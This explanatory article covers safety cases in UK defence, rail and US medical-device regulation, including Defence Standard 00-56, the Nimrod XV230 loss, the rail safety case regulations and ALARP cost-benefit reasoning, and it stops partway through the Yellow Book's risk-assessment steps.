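# Safety cases in defence, rail and medical device regulation

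## What a safety case is and how the idea reached other industries

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear power stations, oil platforms, military aircraft, railways and some medical devices, usually because a regulator or a customer expects one before the system goes into service. The party that wants to run the system explains why it believes the risk is acceptable, and someone else decides whether the argument is convincing. The method is best known for its use in offshore oil, but the UK Ministry of Defence, Britain's railways and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also use it, in rather different ways.

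The definition has changed slightly. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, trace the customary wording to a 1998 manual from Adelard, the London consultancy where both worked. That manual defined a safety case as a body of evidence that provides a convincing argument. Later versions, including the one in the British defence standard on safety, define it as an argument supported by evidence. The order matters because test reports alone don't justify confidence in a system without an argument explaining what they show. The definition also refers to use and environment because a case for a helicopter flying over land does not cover the same helicopter at sea.

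An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can be for any property, such as security. The FDA calls a safety case a "safety assurance case". A safety case report summarises the safety case at one point in time, and the case itself can be far bigger. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors, uses the term "safety case" for all the documentation from early design to decommissioning. At the design stage the case is mostly a statement of intent, and the detailed evidence and analysis come later. Few safety cases are made public, for reasons of security and confidentiality, so outsiders tend to learn about them from accident inquiries.

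### Claim, argument and evidence

For example, two parents might want to be sure that the gate at the top of their stairs will stop their one-year-old from falling. Their claim is that the gate is safe for this child, on this staircase, until the child turns two. Their evidence is the maker's test report on the strength of the frame and latch, their own measurements of the height and gaps, and a record of the weekly tug they give the wall fixings.

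None of those papers shows by itself that the child is safe. The argument has to connect them to that claim. For example, it might start from the premise that a child can get past the gate only by climbing over it, squeezing through it, opening the latch or pushing it down. The height rules out climbing, the gaps rule out squeezing, the test report covers the latch, and the report and the weekly tug together cover pushing.

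Once the parents have written this out, they can easily find the gaps. Their list leaves out the most likely route, an adult forgetting to shut the gate. The maker may have tested the gate on brick, while their wall is plasterboard. If a visiting cousin of the same age opens the latch in ten seconds, the parents have counter-evidence, meaning evidence that a safety claim may be false. They then have to change the gate or give up the claim.

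The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described much the same pattern in 1958, with a "warrant" linking evidence to claim. Bloomfield and Bishop note the likeness but say their own work developed somewhat independently. In an industrial case, each claim splits into smaller claims, often through several layers. Engineers may also support one claim with separate lines of argument, known as "legs", each with its own evidence, so that a mistake in one does not invalidate the whole argument. An independent safety assessor from outside the project then checks the work, since people who have spent years on a design find it hard to see what they missed.

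Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the usual way of drawing such an argument. It came out of the University of York, where Tim Kelly described it in a 1998 doctoral thesis, and it became dominant in UK defence. A rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds the strategy, which is the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller ones, and a circle (a "solution") points to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold the context and the assumptions, and a small diamond under a goal means nobody has developed it yet. For the stair gate, the top rectangle would hold the parents' claim, the parallelogram would hold "argue over every route past the gate", and each of the four rectangles below it would cover one route.

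The drawing makes the argument traceable. A reviewer can pick any circle and follow the lines upward to see which claims lose their support if that test turns out to be worthless. Gaps in the evidence are also easier to spot in the drawing than in several hundred pages of prose.

A tidy diagram can still contain a poor argument. Bloomfield and Bishop report that the breakdown into claims is normally very informal, that authors seldom make their reasoning explicit, and that little guidance exists on which claims to make. They add that context and assumptions are often too detailed for a diagram's boxes and belong in narrative. Bloomfield and Bishop are hardly neutral about GSN, since Adelard, where they work, promotes a rival notation called Claims-Argument-Evidence, but their complaint about missing reasoning applies to users of both.

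### Who has to prove what

A prescriptive rule states which design features or procedures a company must use. For stair gates, it might set the maximum gap between bars. A goal-based rule states the outcome a company must show, such as "a toddler cannot get past", and lets the company choose the method.

The two kinds of rule put the burden of proof in different places. Under a prescriptive rule, the company has to show only that it complied, and whoever wrote the rule has to ensure that compliance is enough to prevent an accident. Bloomfield and Bishop attribute a criticism of this arrangement to two British documents, the 1972 Robens Report on workplace safety law and Lord Cullen's 1990 report on an offshore disaster: if a company follows every rule and people still die, the rules and the people who wrote them look deficient, even though the company was legally responsible all along. Because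 prescriptive rules are based on past experience, they can also soon be out of date in a fast-changing industry, and may stop a company from adopting the best current practice.

Under a goal-based rule, the duty holder (the person or organisation answerable for the risk) must make the safety argument, and any gaps count against them. A safety case is the natural document for it. The company needs people who can construct an argument about risk, and the regulator needs people who can find its flaws. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), a review by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, found that some operators felt they lacked the capability for quantitative assessments.

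Safety cases do not do away with prescriptive rules. In most of the decisions ORR looked at, companies followed a standard or established good practice. ONR expects a nuclear safety case to show that a plant conforms to good engineering practice and to justify any departure. Much of a typical safety case is therefore a claim that the company followed a standard, with an argument that the standard fits.

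### How safe is safe enough

A safety case cannot honestly claim zero risk. The British benchmark is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the duty holder must reduce risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as essentially the same test. Its meaning goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in which the court described a mine owner weighing a risk against the measures needed to avert it.

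Rail companies calculate the benefit of a safety measure by multiplying the expected reduction in risk by the "value of preventing a fatality", according to RSSB, the industry's safety and standards body. This value largely reflects what people say they would pay for a lower risk of death. It was £2,467,000 in 2024, and RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* record a further revision during 2025-26.

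Suppose that a barrier costs £6 million and that engineers expect it to avert 0.05 deaths a year for 20 years, or one death in all. Leaving out injuries, which a real calculation would count as fractions of a death, and any discounting of later years:

- Benefit: 0.05 × 20 × £2,467,000 = £2,467,000
- Cost divided by benefit: £6,000,000 ÷ £2,467,000 ≈ 2.4

The barrier would fail an ordinary investment appraisal, since it costs 2.4 times what it returns. Under ALARP the railway has to fit it unless that ratio counts as grossly disproportionate, and no authoritative case law defines the threshold. ORR cites a rule of thumb that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. It allows a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high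 risks to the public.

With a factor of 3, the railway has to spend up to £7.4 million, so it must fit the barrier. With a factor of 2, the limit is £4.9 million and it may decline. With a factor of 10, the limit is £24.7 million. Whether a barrier is compulsory at a given price therefore depends on who is at risk and how badly. Transport for London and ScotRail typically use a ratio of about 3 to 1. But few operators had a standard ratio, and most told the regulator that they judge each measure on its merits.

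Extreme cases don't need a cost-benefit calculation. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees, which is obviously too much, with spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. In less extreme cases, the least certain number is usually the count of deaths averted, which the duty holder estimates. Smith (2002), in *The UK Rail Industry 1993-2000*, found that experts for different parties at the inquiries into the Ladbroke Grove train crash used the same methods and reached radically different conclusions. ORR therefore warns that cost-benefit analysis should never be the sole argument that a risk is ALARP.

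*Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), a follow-up letter from the rail regulator, describes how Network Rail, which manages most of Britain's track, applied a new cost-benefit tool to recommendations from accident investigators. After a collision at Salisbury, Network Rail considered altering the equipment that stops trains passing red signals, but decided that the changes were not reasonably practicable. It accepted recommendations on managing trackside vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. The vegetation work would also have passed an ordinary investment appraisal, so it doesn't show how much more the law can require a company to spend than such an appraisal would justify.

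### Nuclear, chemicals, oil and after

British nuclear operators had to justify the safety of their plants to an inspectorate long before oil companies did. Parliament introduced licences for commercial reactors in 1959, and licensees had to satisfy the inspectors to build and run a plant. Today a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

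The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations of 1984 extended the approach to chemical works and other sites with large stocks of dangerous substances, whose operators had to send the authorities a written report on the hazards and their controls. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an article on the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft, treats these reports as the first mandatory safety cases in the UK and lists nuclear among the later adopters. This account is hard to reconcile with a 1982 document from the state electricity generator, which Bloomfield and Bishop cite as a source for how to argue the safety of a reactor pressure vessel. Perhaps the 1984 regulations were the first general ones, while nuclear operators already did something similar under individual licences.

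In July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 and recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations made this a legal requirement in 1992. These events gave rise to the common story that safety cases began offshore and spread to other industries.

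The dates fit that story poorly for defence. The first Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's standard for safety management, is dated April 1991. That is five months after Cullen's report, which is very little time to draft and agree a standard. The companion standard on safety-critical software, 00-55, had already appeared in draft in 1989. According to Bloomfield and Bishop, the ministry wrote 00-55 after finding defects in systems already in service, at a time when its suppliers were changing and its own scientific staff was shrinking. It drew on nuclear and aerospace expertise. The wider standard, 00-56, followed partly because people were classifying systems as not safety-critical to avoid 00-55.

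This account comes from participants. Adelard drafted the safety case requirements in the defence standards, and its founders had come to the subject through Sizewell B, so they had reason to remember its nuclear origins well. But they also name Cullen, alongside Robens, as a major influence on British regulators' move towards goal-based rules, and they date the first explicit requirement for a software safety case to the 1997 revision of 00-55. Offshore oil may well have helped the idea spread in defence, but it did not start it.

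The account in which safety cases spread from the offshore oil industry fits rail better, but it is only part of the explanation. Smith writes that industry experts adapted their risk management from both the nuclear and the oil industries as the government broke up and sold British Rail. The rail safety case regulations came in 1994, two years after the offshore ones, so oil was the more recent model.

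The evidence for how the idea reached American medical device regulation is thinner, and it points towards software. The FDA issued its first draft guidance on safety assurance cases for infusion pumps (machines that deliver fluids and drugs into a patient's body) in 2010. Bloomfield and Bishop report that by then the US Department of Homeland Security was already backing assurance cases for security, and a US National Academy of Sciences study had examined evidence-based approaches to assurance. The idea was clearly circulating in Washington, but this doesn't show where the FDA got it.

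### What obliges anyone to write one

A safety case has only the force that a contract, law or guidance gives it, and that force differs across the three sectors. In defence, the safety case is a contractual requirement. The Ministry of Defence writes the standard into its agreement with a supplier, and a supplier that does not deliver an adequate case has failed to deliver part of what the ministry is paying for. The ministry judges whether the case is adequate, but it is also the customer and has its own reasons for wanting the equipment in service. On the railways, from 1994, a company could not lawfully run trains without an accepted safety case. The FDA recommends, but does not require, a safety case from manufacturers seeking clearance to put an infusion pump on the US market. A manufacturer may leave it out and try to satisfy the agency's reviewers by other means.

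## Defence: the safety case as a contract requirement

A company that bids for work under Defence Standard 00-56 must return a compliance matrix, a table showing clause by clause which requirements it will meet, which it won't, and why. The ministry can also strike out clauses irrelevant to the purchase, such as design requirements when it is only buying a service. The agreed table becomes part of the contract, so two suppliers working under the same standard can owe the ministry quite different safety cases.

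### From set methods to evidence

The interim standard of April 1991 set out how a contractor should analyse the hazards of computers and programmable electronics in defence equipment. Issue 2, in 1996, covered whole systems. The contractor had to keep a hazard log, sort possible accidents into risk classes using the standard's tables, and give safety functions an integrity level from 1 to 4. Higher levels required more rigorous development methods. The companion software standard, 00-55, was stricter and called for mathematical specification and proof of the most critical code.

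A contractor could follow all these methods without showing that the finished product was safe. The methods also suited equipment built from scratch for the ministry, but fitted badly with off-the-shelf software, whose makers had never worked to a defence standard. Issue 3, in December 2004, dropped most of the set methods and required an argument and evidence instead. The ministry withdrew 00-55 in 2005, leaving the new 00-56 to cover software as well. It later reissued 00-55 as a standard for "programmable elements", which suggests that the general goals had given too little guidance on software.

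The Ministry of Defence published Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, in June 2007. It mostly tidied Issue 3, and its mandatory part runs to fewer than twenty pages. How much evidence a contractor must provide depends on the risk, the complexity of the system and how unfamiliar the circumstances are. Issue 4 defines ALARP so that the cost of reducing a risk includes any loss of defence capability, which means that even an inexpensive repair can count as costly if it keeps aircraft on the ground.

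The current version, Issue 8, is the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). It differs from Issue 7 mainly in changing every "should" to "shall", so that suppliers could not dispute what they had promised. The rules around the definition of a safety case have changed, but both versions define it the same way, as having to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The FDA later borrowed that wording.

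| | Issue 4 (2007) | Issue 8 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse evidence | Required, under a strategy the contractor agrees with the ministry's duty holder | Required |
| Counter-evidence | The contractor investigates service data that may refute the case | Engineering work must be capable of detecting it, and the safety case report must lead the reader to it |
| Who accepts the risk | Contractor and duty holder together, with an outside arbiter if they disagree | Only the accountable person |

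The last row matters most. Under Issue 4, a contractor was a party to the decision that a risk was acceptable. Under Issue 8, the contractor supplies the safety case, and a named "accountable person" decides whether the risk is ALARP and tolerable. The ministry nominates this person for any equipment the standard covers. The contractor still has its own legal duties and cannot claim the Crown's immunity from prosecution.

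### From the plan to the decision

The Ministry of Defence's guidance to Issue 8 (2023) gives a winch as an example of a product a contractor might supply. Suppose the Navy is buying one.

The contractor first drafts a safety management plan, which says who will do which safety tasks, when and by what methods. The ministry has to agree the plan before any safety work starts. The contractor then looks for hazards from all credible causes, including human error, cyber attack and the winch working as designed but at a dangerous moment. The contractor can see that the drum might trap a sailor's hand, but not whether the Navy plans to swing loads over a crowded deck, so the contract has to say how far the contractor's analysis should extend and what information the Navy will provide.

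Each hazard goes into the hazard log, with its causes, the accidents it could lead to and the state of the controls. For each possible accident, the contractor estimates how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Where numbers aren't practicable, it may use a justified judgement of the reasonable worst case if the ministry agrees. It must record its assumptions and calculations so that someone else could reconstruct the estimate.

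The standard sets an order for reducing the risk. The contractor should first try to remove the hazard, then to substitute something less dangerous, then to add engineering controls such as a guard over the drum. Procedures, protective gloves and monitoring come after that. The contractor shows how far it has applied the ALARP principle, but it doesn't decide whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

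The safety case draws on all this work. It needs diverse evidence, such as a calculation of the cable's strength and a separate load test. The contractor then writes a safety case report for the accountable person who is buying the winch, and a much shorter "command summary" for the officer who will use the winch. The full safety case may stay with the contractor. If the ministry later wants another firm to maintain the winch, it will get the full safety case only if the contract requires the contractor to hand it over.

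A safety committee brings together the contractor, which knows the machine, and the ministry, which knows what risks it can accept and how sailors will use the machine. The contractor's own auditor checks that people followed the plan. The ministry may also appoint an independent safety auditor, who can also assess whether the plan was any good, but the standard does not require this. The ministry's internal procedure distinguishes several kinds of signature on a safety case report. One person may agree that the report fairly describes the situation, another may endorse it as meeting policy, and a third may authorise it and take on the responsibility, after which the accountable person decides.

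The safety case remains subject to revision after the winch goes to sea. A contractor that supports equipment in service must compare accident reports, defects and actual use with the predictions in the safety case, and propose a remedy where they differ.

Issue 8 treats a failed test, an accident or a change in the operating environment as possible counter-evidence. Autonomous systems complicate this because they may behave unexpectedly by design, so the contractor has to work out whether a surprise is normal or a sign of danger. Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the part of the software that meets it, but according to a note in the standard, this may be impossible for a machine-learned component. The contractor must then preserve the intent of the requirement and offer "alternative arguments" that keep the hazard log valid. The note gives no criteria for judging whether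 such an argument is good enough. Other notes call for early planning to preserve large, fast-changing data sets, and for automatic logging where a remote system might have an accident that nobody sees.

Nor can the standard make people care about the answer. It encourages a good safety culture but admits that a contract cannot enforce one.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to examine the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the accident was avoidable and that the aircraft's safety case had been the best chance to prevent it.

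Fuel had escaped and met a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines. According to Human Factors 101, this happened in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and that the crew could not reach. The danger had built up through three design decisions. The original aircraft of about 1969 had a "cross-feed" duct, which took hot air from one engine to start another. In about 1979 engineers added a second hot duct to supply extra cooling equipment, and in 1989 they fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling, which created a new way for fuel to spill.

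A competent safety case should have caught this combination. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, identified and assessed hazards in the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team dealt with what was left, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

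BAE listed the fire hazard from the hot ducts as hazard H73, but it left 40% of its listed hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. These figures come from the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. The Review's verdict that the safety case "missed the key dangers" could therefore mislead, because BAE had recorded this danger but nobody assessed it properly.

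The project team later closed H73 as "tolerable". The team leader told the inquest that an explosion in that part of the aircraft had been graded "improbable", according to the trade news site Army Technology. Yet Nimrods had a long history of fuel leaks. Chapter 13 of the Review criticises the ministry for failing to monitor the trend in leaks or analyse past duct failures, although both were needed to judge how likely such a fire was. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. The team signed off the safety case four months later with the fire risk in the wrong category.

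The Review blamed all three organisations. BAE had rushed the work. At the handover meetings in 2004 it led the ministry and QinetiQ to believe the job was complete and deliberately didn't tell them how many hazards it had left open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, hadn't read BAE's reports carefully and hadn't followed its own safety management plan. QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check, but it approved the work without reading the reports and relied on the people it was meant to be checking.

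All of them assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. When people already take the conclusion for granted, producing a safety case becomes a paperwork exercise. The ministry was also poorly equipped to notice this. A team that reviewed the fleet's airworthiness in 1998 had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and years of cuts, reorganisation and outsourcing followed.

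BAE disputed part of this. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes its statement that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". The exact source of the fuel does remain uncertain, because most of the wreckage disappeared in Afghanistan, but that does not excuse a safety case that left so many hazards unassessed. Human Factors 101 reports that the ministry commissioned another safety case after the accident, which cost over £3 million in consultancy fees.

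### What Haddon-Cave wanted and what the ministry did

The Review treated Nimrod as a severe example of a common problem. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases were too long, obscurely worded, and padded to justify the consultants' invoices. Outside firms wrote them with little help from the people who flew or maintained the aircraft. For old aircraft, the writers dug out decades of design documents but paid too little attention to the effects of age. Auditors checked the process and ignored the substance, and the finished cases went unused.

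The Review drew on a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, in which Tim Kelly, whose thesis had described Goal Structuring Notation, had made some of the same criticisms. In what he called an "apologetic" safety case, the writers explain that a known defect is acceptable because a redesign would be too expensive or embarrassing. In another of his examples, they claim that every hazard is under control but refer the reader to a hazard log where this is much less clear. Kelly, though closely associated with safety case diagrams, also warned that colourful ones can make a weak argument look strong. He thought that too many projects had people who could write a safety case but not enough who could look for its flaws.

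The Ministry of Defence's own reasons for wanting safety cases may have encouraged some of this. Its safety case procedure points out that courts give written evidence more weight than verbal testimony, and that written records make up for high staff turnover. Both are sensible reasons to keep good records, but records can serve these purposes without identifying any hazards.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", because the old name led people to assume safety when they were supposed to test it. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the six principles he proposed for them under the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. "Home-grown" meant that the people who run the aircraft should write as much of the case as possible themselves. Haddon-Cave (2017) promoted risk cases again in *Zen and the Art of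 Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, this time to nuclear engineers.

The ministry still uses the term "safety case". In December 2009 the Defence Secretary told Parliament how the government was carrying out the Review's recommendations. The response focused on a new aviation authority, the management of airworthiness and the ministry's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority began work in 2010 as a regulator inside the ministry but separate from the teams that buy and fly aircraft.

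Under the authority's rules, the only recognised safety case for military aircraft is now the air system safety case. It belongs to an operating duty holder, a senior officer answerable for the lives of the people who fly. A contractor's analysis of the same aircraft is only a "safety assessment" that feeds into it, so a manufacturer can no longer hand over a safety case that the operators have barely seen. The case must also cover more than the equipment, including training, personnel and logistics. The authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, Issue 3, explains the claim, argument and evidence structure and includes a chapter on pitfalls drawn from Nimrod.

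Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation, counts the authority among the most significant results of the Review, but the authority regulates only aviation. In 2021 David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, reviewed the Army's Ajax armoured vehicle after its noise and vibration raised fears for soldiers' hearing. King found that the ministry's procurement system still did not give safety the same weight as cost, schedule and military capability.

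### Whether arguing for safety makes people miss danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is at fault. In a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, and design out any hazards they find. Nimrod fits her account well. Haddon-Cave called safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, and warned that notations such as Kelly's could tempt authors to assume their conclusion and then collect support for it.

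Defenders usually reply that bad safety cases are to blame, and they too can quote the Review. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites the Review's finding that a properly prepared case would have saved XV230, and infers that safety cases are crucial if people use them effectively. This inference is a fair reading of the Review but a weak answer to Leveson, because anyone can say after an accident that the safety case was not a proper one. She claims that the method makes such failures more likely.

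In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson disputes Leveson's suggestion that governments adopted safety-case regulation under pressure from the companies they regulate. He argues that safety cases demand more of companies than prescriptive rules did, and that Lord Cullen recommended them because prescription alone was not enough. He may well be right about the North Sea, but this does not address the psychological part of Leveson's argument.

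The better reply is to give somebody the job of looking for problems. Kelly wanted this when he complained about the shortage of critics, and Issue 8 partly does it with its rules on counter-evidence. The standard also now lists STPA, a hazard analysis method that Leveson helped develop, among those a contractor may use. STPA starts by asking which control actions could lead to an accident, so an engineer can do the kind of search she recommends and still put the results into a safety case. But the contractor who has to look for counter-evidence also wants the ministry to accept the equipment, and the independent auditor remains optional.

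There is not much data to settle the argument. Sujan and colleagues (2016) note that critics have found little evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases* (2021), reject some of the objections but concede that empirical evidence of the benefits is limited.

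## Rail: operators' safety cases and the Yellow Book

In Britain's rail industry, "safety case" can mean two different documents. An operator's safety case described how a company managed safety, and a company generally could not run trains or stations without one from 1994 until a reform abolished these cases in 2006. An engineering safety case, which engineers still write, sets out the argument that one new system or change, such as a signalling computer, is safe to put into service.

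### The track owner as judge

Until 1994 British Rail ran both the trains and the track. The government then gave the track and signals to a new company, Railtrack, and split the trains between about 25 passenger companies and a few freight companies. Poor management at one train company could now cause an accident on Railtrack's track that killed another company's passengers.

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* set up a chain of acceptance. Railtrack had to write its own safety case and get HSE to accept it before it could accept anyone else's. A train company sent its safety case to Railtrack, which had to accept it at least 28 days before the first train ran. If Railtrack refused, the company had 28 days to appeal to the Secretary of State.

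*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* defined a safety case as a document containing the particulars listed in its schedules. Anything else a company put in did not legally count as part of the safety case. The particulars included a description of the operation and equipment, the company's safety policy, the significant findings of its risk assessment, and details of its management system and audits. A reader could learn who trained the drivers and who checked the training. The regulations did not require companies to make a claim about a particular train and break it down into smaller claims with evidence for each.

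Railtrack and HSE also applied different tests. HSE had to be "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in it". Railtrack had only to be satisfied that the parts of a train company's case affecting Railtrack's own legal duties would allow Railtrack to meet those duties. Poor arrangements for protecting a company's catering staff from scalds, for example, were probably no concern of Railtrack's. HSE received a copy of each case that Railtrack accepted, and could inspect the company as it could any other employer, but nobody had to accept the rest of the case as adequate. Railtrack also earned its income by charging these companies to use the track, so it had a commercial interest in whether their cases were accepted.

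Under the 1994 Regulations, a company had to follow the procedures in its accepted safety case, and breaking them was a criminal offence. It had a defence if following them would have been unsafe and there was no time to revise the case, or if someone else's failure to cooperate had caused the breach. It also had to revise the case whenever appropriate, seek acceptance for any material change and review all of it at least every three years. The threat of prosecution made it harder for a company to ignore its safety case once it was accepted, though it may also have encouraged companies to describe their procedures vaguely.

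### Ladbroke Grove and the change of judge

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside Paddington station in London, and hit a high-speed train almost head-on. The crash killed 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times since 1993, and the commuter train's driver had qualified less than two weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into this crash. In his first report, in June 2001, he criticised Thames Trains' driver training and Railtrack's failure to deal with the signal. Both companies had safety cases that had been accepted, but describing a training programme and a way of following up incidents doesn't show whether either works.

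Within weeks of the crash, ministers were planning to take safety functions away from Railtrack. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000*, which took effect on 31 December 2000, made HSE responsible for judging every operator's safety case. Cullen's second report, on the management and regulation of safety, came out in September 2001, too late to have prompted the change. He supported keeping safety cases, with HSE accepting them, and recommended an independent body to investigate accidents, which became the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

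Under the 2000 Regulations, a train company sent its case to HSE and to Railtrack at the same time. Railtrack had to commission an independent assessment, examine the case itself and send HSE a recommendation with its reasons. Railtrack still considered only its own duties, but HSE now applied the wider test to the whole case. HSE could decide without Railtrack's recommendation if it gave reasonable notice. It could also order a company to revise an accepted case.

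The contents changed less than the procedure. A minister's answer in Hansard (2002), the record of parliamentary debates, lists risk assessment, staff competence, control of contractors, incident investigation and "compliance with safety cases" among the subjects. The MP who asked the question also wanted the addresses where the public could inspect the cases, a level of access that is unusual for safety cases.

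### What the operators' cases cost

HSE's *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations* (2003), by the engineering consultancy BOMEL, examined how the regulations had affected safety and the companies since 1994. BOMEL also tried to establish what conditions had been like before then. It sent a questionnaire to the industry, and about half of all duty holders supplied cost figures. BOMEL converted some of their staff hours into money at 2003 pay rates and multiplied the average cost by the number of companies. ORR's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2008), also by BOMEL, reproduces the results.

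| | First case, 1994 | New case, 2000 | Total, 1994–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical company | £109,000 | £123,000 | £643,000 |
| Heritage railway | No data | £5,000 | £36,000 |
| Track owner | £5.1 million | £1.05 million | £8.1 million |

The first two columns cover writing the case and getting it accepted. The total also includes audits, reviews, revisions and everyday work on the case. BOMEL estimated that safety cases cost the whole industry £51.6 million over the ten years, including £7.4 million for assessing and auditing other people's cases. About £10 million was the extra cost of the 2000 Regulations, which required companies to resubmit their cases.

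That comes to about £5 million a year. At the rail industry's 2024 value for preventing a death, and allowing roughly for inflation, the regime would have been worth its cost if it prevented three or four deaths a year. Accident figures can't show whether it did. Between 2002 and 2006, for instance, the number of trains passing red signals fell only from 383 to 350 a year, while the most dangerous of these incidents fell from 105 to 18. But during those years the industry was fitting equipment that automatically brakes a train at a red signal, which is a much more likely explanation than better safety cases.

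The government's aims for the replacement reflect the main complaint. It wanted a system that was "less bureaucratic, and quicker for duty holders", with inspectors spending less time assessing safety cases and more time checking how companies controlled risks in practice.

### Certificates instead of cases

The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006, known as ROGS, ended the operator's safety case. ORR explained that Britain had to implement a European directive on railway safety, and that this was a good opportunity to consolidate the existing rules, so one set of regulations replaced three. Responsibility for rail safety moved from HSE to ORR in April 2006.

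A main-line train operator now needs a safety certificate, and the company that manages the track needs a safety authorisation. ORR issues both based on the applicant's safety management system, which is the organisation, procedures and responsibilities the applicant uses to control safety from day to day. ORR says it assesses whether the system is "capable" of doing its job. The operator has to renew its certificate every five years. The old safety case had also mostly described a management system, so the main line changed less than the new names suggest.

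ROGS made larger changes elsewhere. Fewer operators needed formal permission to work on the railway. The London Underground, tramways and heritage railways no longer needed the regulator's approval before introducing new equipment, but had to get an independent competent person to verify its safety. ROGS also required train companies and track managers to cooperate to keep the railway as a whole safe. Railtrack's power over other companies' safety cases had served this purpose more crudely.

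For ORR's 2008 study, BOMEL surveyed the industry soon after the change. Of the 26 respondents, 18 agreed that safety standards had been maintained so far, and 13 thought ROGS had already changed how their organisation managed safety. One reason they gave was that attention had moved from the content of the safety case to the company's own standards. The savings are less clear. One train operator estimated that its certificate application took 50 hours of work, while two others estimated 150 days each. Some of this difference is probably due to what each company chose to count.

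The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks official estimates of the cost of regulation, reported in 2016 that the government had originally expected ROGS to cost business between £5 million and £9.4 million a year. The government also expected savings to follow as demands for information fell. The lower figure is about what the safety case regime had cost, but the two are not directly comparable because ROGS covers more kinds of railway and work.

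The *Second post implementation review of the ROGS* recommended keeping the regulations unchanged, despite some complaints from the industry. The RPC noted that only 9% of duty holders had responded to the review's survey. The government declined to put a money value on the effects, arguing that collecting the figures would burden companies too much given the regulations' fairly low impact. That approach is defensible, but it means the review doesn't establish whether certificates are cheaper or safer than safety cases.

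New Zealand still requires rail safety cases under its Railways Act. *How do I structure a safety case*, guidance from the country's transport agency, NZTA, says the law does not prescribe a structure. It suggests framing each section as a question and showing how everyday activities support the organisation's commitment to safety. A safety case written this way is closer to an argument than the particulars Britain asked for in 1994.

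### The Yellow Book

The British industry's usual guide to the engineering case was *Engineering Safety Management*, better known as the Yellow Book. Railtrack published Issue 3 in 2000, and RSSB published Issue 4 in 2007. The guidance was not legally binding, but a customer could require it in a contract, and a company that followed it could more easily show that it had met its legal duties.

Issue 3 divided the assessment of risk into seven steps. Suppose that a railway wants to install new automatic barriers at a level crossing.

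1. Identify the hazards. One is that the barriers stay up as a train approaches.
2. Analyse the causes. A train detector might fail, and engineers estimate that this would leave the barriers up once in ten years.
3. Analyse the consequences. Usually the road is empty or the motorist sees the train, and perhaps one such failure in 50 ends in a collision.
4. Estimate the losses. If a collision kills half a person on average, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001 deaths a year.
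5. Look for options to reduce the risk, such as a second detector.
6. Work out the impact of each option. If the second detector halves the failures, it prevents 0.0005 deaths a year.
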